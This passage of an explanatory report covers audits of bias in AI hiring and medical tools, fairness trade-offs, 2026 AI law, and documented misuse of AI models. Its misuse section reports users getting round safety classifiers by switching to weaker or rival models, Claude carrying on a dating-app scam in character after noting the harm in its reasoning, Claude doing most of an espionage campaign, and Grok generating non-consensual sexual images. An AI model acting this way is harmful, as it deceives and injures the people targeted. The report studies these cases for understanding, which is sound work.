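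Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. With 50 men and 50 women, rates of 30% and 20% give z = 1.15, which is too low. With 200 of each, the same rates give z = 2.31, which is high enough to count as evidence that the employer's selection is biased. A matched-pair audit can avoid small samples because a researcher can create as many pairs as the test needs.

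Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation and does not prove that an employer broke the law. The rule looks only at outcomes, so it can flag a fair test if the groups differ in relevant skills. It can also miss an unfair one if an auditor pools different jobs. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two positions:

| Position | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
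| A | 50% | 30% | 0.60, against women |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0.60, against men |
| A and B pooled | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the rule by a wide margin, yet the pooled figures show perfect equality. The PNAS study's average is similarly near zero because opposite gaps nearly cancel out.

### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling data had hidden gaps in real hiring. They used records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

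Pymetrics used classifiers, not language models, to score job applicants. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics did not recommend those who scored below 0.5. The employer was then likely to reject them without a person looking at their applications.

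Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, and the company's researchers had earlier reached a similar result. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data, and those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, and those received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

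If every group had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The true numbers are probably higher, because most applicants did not state their race.

The researchers also looked for systemic rejection, in which a person is rejected from every position they apply to. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision were independent and had that chance of rejection, only about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions, and about 0.02% from all ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions. But when the researchers used each position's actual rate, systemic rejection was still more common than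 chance would predict.

One likely cause is that pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a poor performance counted against an applicant at other employers too. In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not all use the same screening system, and repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict.

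The researchers had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its classifiers to see whether applying more widely would help. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the classifiers. But people would have to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm shuts people out of jobs. If each firm hires the best candidate still available, someone the first firm passes over may rank first at the next. This objection is fair for ranking but applies less well to pymetrics, which used a fixed cut-off. A stronger objection is that Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so some people may have been a poor fit for every job they applied for. That would not undo the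 finding of adverse impact, which requires no such measure.

### A test in medicine

Most of these audits have looked at hiring, but the method also works elsewhere. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no information about the patient's background and the rest with labels for race, income, housing, sexuality or gender identity. The models made recommendations about urgency, tests and treatment, giving more than 1.7 million answers in all.

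The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients with labels such as "Black", "homeless" or "LGBTQIA+". For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary.

Some of these labels could matter to a good doctor, since a patient without a home, for instance, may need a different plan for leaving hospital. But it is hard to see why income should decide who needs a scan when the symptoms are the same. Comparing the recommendations with doctors' judgement also helps to show which version is wrong, whereas an audit of CVs usually shows only that two versions differ.

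### Do artificial prompts exaggerate the bias?

Researchers wrote the prompts in all of the audits above, and a real employer might write something different. A prompt that states an applicant's gender draws attention to it. A forced choice between two identical CVs also turns even a slight preference into a decision. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) found that the gap between men and women was not apparent when models rated one CV at a time. Models also judged dialect more harshly in side-by-side comparisons. Someone who knows only the results of forced choices could easily overestimate the bias of a system that scores applicants separately.

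But tests with artificial prompts can also miss bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts, on which models showed little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

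The pymetrics records are evidence that bias also occurs outside the laboratory. The games gave the classifiers no explicit information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from each classifier, yet adverse impact appeared among real job applicants. However, the records come from a different technology and end in 2022, so they cannot show how large the gaps are when language models screen CVs. To measure those gaps, researchers would need similar records from employers who use language models, and Bommasani and colleagues expect such data to be hard to get unless the law requires access. The audits are good evidence that group labels change what models recommend, but weak evidence of how many people lose a job or miss a scan as a result.

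### Political slant

Models can also favor some viewpoints, for example by helping one side of a political argument more than the other. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in late 2025, OpenAI tested its own models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded anywhere from neutral to heavily partisan. Another model graded the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models. Emotionally charged liberal questions pulled answers away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated from a sample of real use that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, but that share depends heavily on how few conversations are about politics.

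Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* gave each model the same request from opposite political sides, such as for an essay defending each party's health policy, and had Claude grade whether the two answers were equally helpful. Over 1,350 pairs, Claude rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The gaps among the top three are too small to mean much, especially since Anthropic makes both the grader and one of the models compared.

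In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least.

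These results are compatible because each study defined neutrality differently. Anthropic measured whether a model treated two opposite requests equally, OpenAI looked for particular faults in single answers, and Westwood and colleagues measured how American readers perceived the answers. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still sound left-wing when answering an ordinary question about taxes.

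The definitions can also conflict with accuracy. If supporters of one party are more likely to reject a well-established finding about the climate or vaccines, a correct answer will seem slanted to them, but giving both sides equal weight would be misleading. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality. Equal treatment is a reasonable target on questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, but someone still has to decide which positions to include.

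## What can reduce bias, and what does the law require?

Developers can reduce bias when they choose training data, during post-training, or by modifying the finished model's internals. The employer or hospital that uses the model can add instructions and check its decisions. These remedies all work to some degree, but they fail in different ways.

### Changing the training data

One remedy is to give some documents more weight. Suppose again that 70% of the sentences about a job use "he", although men hold 60% of the jobs. A developer can multiply the loss on the "he" sentences by 0.6/0.7 and the loss on the "she" sentences by 0.4/0.3. The average loss then becomes

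−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6, the true share. Showing the model some documents more often than others has much the same effect.

Reweighting works badly when there is little text to reweight. To raise a dialect from 0.007% of documents to 1%, a developer would have to repeat each document more than 140 times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to about four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. Repeating the documents would also repeat the advertisers' imitations of the dialect.

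Documentation helps people find such problems. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a record of where it came from, whom it covers and what its makers removed. But these records only reduce bias if developers act on them. Four years after Dodge and colleagues reported the damage done by C4's word list, Deas and colleagues found that most filters still disproportionately removed text in African American English.

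Developers can also write counterfactual examples. They copy a training example, change only the group, and train the model to treat both versions alike, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ (f(x) − f(x′))²

Here f(x) is the model's score for the original, f(x′) is its score for the copy, and λ sets the size of the penalty for a difference between them. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used swapped copies to train programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs had scored 21.1 points higher when the right answer fitted a gender stereotype than when it contradicted one. Training on the gender-swapped copies, together with correcting how the programs represented words, removed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

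Results with language models are more mixed. When Kondapally and colleagues trained a model on paired tweets in 2026, some gaps between dialects narrowed and others widened. The copy has to change everything that reveals the group and nothing else, which is hard. In the PNAS study, for instance, the wording of the CVs usually revealed the applicant's gender even without names and pronouns.

### Post-training and instructions

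Post-training rewards the model for answers that raters consider fair. This works well on prejudice that raters can see. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it removed most of a model's agreement with openly racist statements, but bias on the indirect word task rose. A developer could instead reward the model for treating matched pairs alike, but making good copies would be difficult here too.

An employer who rents a model usually can't retrain it, but can tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions brought bias close to zero with the simple prompts used in earlier studies, but they failed with realistic prompts, which made models favour Black and female candidates. Adding Meta's name, location and company culture raised the racial gap in interview rates from 2 to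 11 percentage points for the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the bias stayed about the same after they deleted those phrases.

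Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the sign of race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer could not have caught the problem by reading that reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gaps may be a different size in current ones. But an employer who relies on an instruction should test it with the full prompt they will use.

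### Editing the model's internal representations

At each layer of its network, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions of race and gender, using a set of invented scenarios. They averaged the activations for each of two groups, took the difference, rescaled it and shortened it to length 1 to get a direction u. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a CV, the method changes each activation v to

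v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and the sum covers race and gender. If texts about men average 3 along the gender direction and texts about women average 1, then b is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.8. Whatever lies in other directions, including most of what the model has registered about skills and experience, stays as it was.

In four open-weight models, this edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was whether the applicant belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version, which set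 the component along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Editing the model's activations looks like the most dependable of the remedies tested on realistic hiring prompts. But it requires access to those activations, which customers of closed models such as ChatGPT don't have. The tests compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and left out age and disability. The edit would probably do harm in tasks where sex matters, such as choosing a drug dose, so an operator would have to limit it to certain decisions.

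### Checking decisions, and why fairness criteria conflict

The last remedy is to compare outcomes by group, regardless of what caused them. An auditor computes the impact ratio for each position and holds back any system that fails. Bommasani and colleagues used this comparison to find the adverse impact in the pymetrics records.

An employer cannot tell from a failed check what to change. Lowering the cut-off for one group would close the gap, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from setting different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. Reasonable measures of fairness can also conflict, even in a simple case.

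Take two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. A screen passes 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people in each group, so it makes errors at the same rate in both. From group A it passes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, so 80% of those who pass are qualified. From group B it passes 16 of each, so only 50% are. In general,

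share qualified among those passed = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of the group that is qualified, t is the share of qualified people who pass, and f is the share of unqualified people who pass. If p differs between the groups while t and f are the same, the result has to differ too.

An employer could change the screen for group B to equalise something else, while group A still has 50 people passing:

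| What the screen equalises | Number passed in B | Qualified among those passed (A, B) | Unqualified people who pass (A, B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 32 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 0.64 |
| Share qualified among those passed | 20 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 0.40 |
| Selection rates | 50 | 80%, at most 40% | 20%, at least 37.5% | 1.00 |

The second row assumes that 80% of qualified people in group B still pass. Only the last row satisfies the four-fifths rule, and in that row at least 30 of the 50 people who pass from group B are unqualified.

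Chouldechova (2017) proved the general result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that, unless both groups have the same share of qualified people or the prediction is perfect, a score cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also be equally accurate, on average, for qualified people in both groups and for unqualified people in both groups.

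Both papers came after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimated whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated a higher risk. The program's maker answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, the two measures could not both be equal for Black and white defendants.

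A more accurate screen reduces part of this conflict but cannot settle which measure to use. If the screen passed 95% of qualified and 5% of unqualified people, 95% of those it passed in group A would be qualified, compared with 83% in group B. But the impact ratio would fall from 0.64 to 0.46, because the pass rates would more closely reflect the difference in qualifications between the groups.

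The arithmetic also depends on knowing who is qualified. If "qualified" means "resembles the people we hired before", as in Amazon's abandoned program, some of the difference between the groups may result from past discrimination. The conflict is small if the groups have similar numbers of qualified people. With 50 and 45, the original screen would give shares of 80% and 77%.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

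Attempts to remove bias can overcorrect. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the soldiers it drew were Black or Asian. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests share this flaw because they count any difference in treatment as an error. The US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer about men and women is wrong. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may also do more harm than calling a girl one. The researchers wrote 16,000 questions in eight scenarios and separated questions of fact from questions of value, because only factual answers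 can be checked against a record. Tests on ten models showed that difference awareness, the ability to treat groups differently when appropriate, is separate from what ordinary fairness tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias may reduce it.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests another explanation for the low scores. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike when they have to find a difference and judge its importance at the same time. Splitting the task into finding the relevant difference and then deciding gave significantly better results across four benchmarks and ten models. If this explanation is right, some overcorrection is closer to a reasoning error than to a skewed association, and better reasoning should reduce it. Better reasoning would not settle disagreements about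 which differences ought to count.

### The law in December 2026

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Systems used for recruitment and credit scoring count as high-risk.

None of this applies yet. An amending regulation adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for such uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December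 2027* that the duties themselves have not changed. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem. Article 10 will also be awkward to apply to a screening tool built on another company's model, because the company selling the tool usually can't inspect the pretraining data.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the state replaced the law with a narrower act, which starts on 1 January 2027. Organisations must then tell people when software materially influences a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or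 medical care. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 offenders get 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). People can still sue under older discrimination law, and the act sets out how courts should divide the fault between developer and user.

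It is uncertain how firmly Colorado will enforce this. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended because of xAI's suit, but that suit challenges the old law, and the state's draft rules keep the January date. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), complains that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve more months.

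The new act is better suited to catching errors than bias. A person reviewing one rejected application can notice a misread date but will usually miss a preference that shows only across hundreds of applications. California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules generally require businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. A tool used only to assess applicants' ability is exempt if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives employers a reason to test it.

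New York City has required such tests since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't cover age or disability. It also defines these tools so narrowly that many employers can conclude theirs aren't covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18.

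Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely looked for violations. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to become more aggressive in its enforcement generally (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

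*Mobley v. Workday* may matter more than any of these new rules, because it tests whether existing discrimination law applies to a company that makes hiring software. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after employers using the software had repeatedly rejected him. The suit alleges discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims go ahead, including one that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications.

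The court has not decided whether the software is biased. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. The dispute shows how hard it is to prove bias without records that link scores to groups.

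### Discrimination or political slant?

A federal order defines bias differently. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements, with some exceptions for judgements that the user asks for or can easily see. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology, and cites images like Gemini's as evidence of the problem.

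The order applies only to federal purchases, but it is now affecting contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued an AI contract clause around the start of October 2026 (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon followed with guidance for its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had objected to parts of the draft clause, and the neutrality principles were among the points in dispute (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

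The two views were opposed in a court case over Colorado's first law. The law's supporters see bias mainly as harm to groups. To them, a screen that rejects far more Black applicants without good reason is unfair even if nobody intended it, and developers should have to look for such effects because applicants can't. The Justice Department (2026) argued that making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes forces them to take race and sex into account, which violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. On this view, correcting for different outcomes is itself a form of bias and may make a model's answers less true.

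Evidence supports both concerns. The pymetrics records show adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants in real hiring. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates over white and male candidates with identical qualifications, and both sides should recognise that a white man rejected for that reason has grounds for complaint. Both should also accept the matched-pair test, because a model that scores the same CV differently under two names is treating people by group, whichever group benefits.

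The two sides disagree about a screen that passes this test but still selects one group much less often. Supporters of the Colorado law would require the employer to show that the screen measures something the job needs, and to look for an alternative with a smaller gap. Their opponents would allow the screen unless someone had meant to discriminate. In the example of the two groups of 100, a perfectly accurate screen would pass 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. Auditing the model cannot settle whether the employer has any further obligation to the second group.

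## How does misuse differ from a model's failure, and how much does a model add?

Bias can harm people even when nobody intends it to, whereas misuse starts with a person who has a harmful or unethical purpose and usually requires a model that works.

Making a model more capable fixes failures caused by a lack of capability, but it can make misuse worse. Suppose a charity worker and a fraudster each ask for a warm, fluent letter in a language they write badly. A model that writes well helps the charity worker, but it also helps the fraudster cheat people. A weaker model limits the fraudster because its clumsy letter wouldn't work for either of them.

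Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a scientist outside the United States who spent several weeks using Claude to plan research on bird flu. Such research could help doctors recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the scientist used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given. It does not claim that the scientist meant any harm.

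A failure does not always stop a misuser for long. The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test flight apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to ask Claude why.

### Cases between misuse and error

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Their aim was legitimate and the model failed, so this was a capability shortfall. The lawyers were also at fault because they could have looked the cases up. A better model would invent fewer cases, but more lawyers might then skip the check.

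Other uses are not clearly illegal, but many people think them wrong. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's members learned of this only afterwards, and many were furious. The models had done what the researchers asked, so members would still have had reason to object if the models had been more capable.

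Undisclosed ghostwriting is harder to judge, because whether it is dishonest depends on what the reader expects. Few people mind that a politician didn't write a speech alone, but a teacher marking an essay does mind if the student had a ghostwriter, because the mark is supposed to measure what the student can do. The text could be the same in both cases, so a developer could not tell from the model's output alone which use was dishonest.

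### How to calculate uplift

A fraudster who uses a model might have succeeded without it. Uplift measures the difference:

U = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the chance of success with the model, and p₀ is the chance with the best alternative. If a model raises the chance from 10% to 12%, the uplift is 2 percentage points. Over 1,000 attempts, that means 120 successes instead of 100.

The result depends heavily on what the misuser would otherwise have used. If a free open-weight model would already have raised the chance to 11.5%, a company's model adds only half a point, or five successes. Misusers switch between models. Anthropic found a reseller that served scientists in countries where Claude is not available. When Claude would refuse a biology request, the reseller sent it to another company's model. When several models are about equally good, each one's uplift over the others is close to zero,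 even if together they add a great deal to what people could do before. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model adds little while the overall risk rises.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts. Models often make attempts cheaper, so people make more of them. With N₀ attempts before and N₁ after,

extra successes = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

If the chance of success stays at 10% but the number of attempts rises from 1,000 to 3,000, there are 200 more successes with no uplift per attempt. Anthropic defines uplift more broadly, in a way that can include this effect, as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of their operations.

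### Fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of a model letting people make more attempts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation in old kinds of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that such groups were fitting AI into their existing routines to work faster and make fewer mistakes.

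By 2026 a model could run the conversations itself. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people, while advertising that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also paid real people, about one for every three personas, to do what the model, Claude, couldn't, such as appear on a video call.

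A worker who typed one message a minute for eight hours would send 480 a day. The studio would have needed about 350 such workers, seven days a week, to match Claude's output. This comparison shows roughly how much labour the model added, but not how much harm. Anthropic did not report how much money the users lost.

Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, which is a legitimate use. In a few exchanges, including some where users disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but kept answering in character.

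### Sexual images made without consent

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's assistant Grok to undress women in photographs other people had posted, and Grok replied in public with the edited pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group judged the finished images and not the requests, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented.

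X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January, and within a week it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

Apps that make fake nude pictures had existed for years, so Grok may have added little to what a determined person could do. But it was free and worked in a reply under the victim's post, and the number of attempts rose sharply. Most of the requests needed no jailbreak, because the safeguards allowed them.

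Bengio and colleagues concluded that fraud and sexual images made without consent are both well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Nobody has comparable figures for such images across all tools.

### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider reach. OpenAI found the first and last operations in this table, and Anthropic found the others:

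| Operation | What the model helped to make | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns about US data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | One |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| A Turkish company's platform for influencing Malaysian politics | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, and false dossiers | Two |
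| One man's pro-opposition fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| A pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
| A Russian front organisation in Latin America | Mainly internal reports, and some forged documents | Five |

The amount of text a model wrote has little to do with how many people an operation reached. Most of the French agency's articles drew almost no response. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that most of the Chinese posts also got little or no engagement. The radio station, however, already had listeners. Anthropic found that operations reached the most real people when state media carried the material.

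The Latin American operation, which OpenAI described on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, had the widest reach and probably relied least on AI. It was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Their front, a supposed research centre, hired people in Latin America who did not know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

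An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier Russian campaign that created a fake think tank in Israel, with a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia, but apparently reached fairly small audiences.

So far, models have made propaganda much cheaper to produce but have not made people notice it. However, the categories measure reach, and an article with few readers could still persuade some of them.

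### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also slowed the attackers down because it sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as secret.

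AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent confirmation. The share of the work that Claude did also doesn't measure uplift. A skilled group might have attacked the same 30 organisations by hand, in which case Claude saved it time and labour but did not help it reach new victims.

A model probably adds more for people with fewer resources. Anthropic's September 2026 report found that the method had since spread to criminals and lone activists, who attacked many victims at once, which would previously have taken a team. One criminal group stole data belonging to about 200 organisations by breaking into a company that supplied software to them all. Some break-ins went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. Yet none of the attacks used a technique new to defenders, and people directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

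Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI systems to work together, rather than for their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was writing malware and similar tools, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did.

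The newest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from 16 November, reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work on their own. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

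### What company reports leave out

Most of this record comes from the companies whose models people misused, often because only they can read the conversations. But a provider counts only the misuse it detects. If 832 banned accounts are half of those that misused its model for cyberattacks, the total is about 1,660. If they are a tenth, it is 8,320. Nobody knows what share providers detect. A rise in reported cases can also mean that detection has improved, so it is weak evidence that misuse has grown.

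The published cases are not a random sample even of the detected ones. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, but a network can be one person or a large organisation, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites, and may use several models. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to trace, because people can run them on their own machines. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a system for watching the country's roughly 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so it could keep running after Anthropic banned the consultant.

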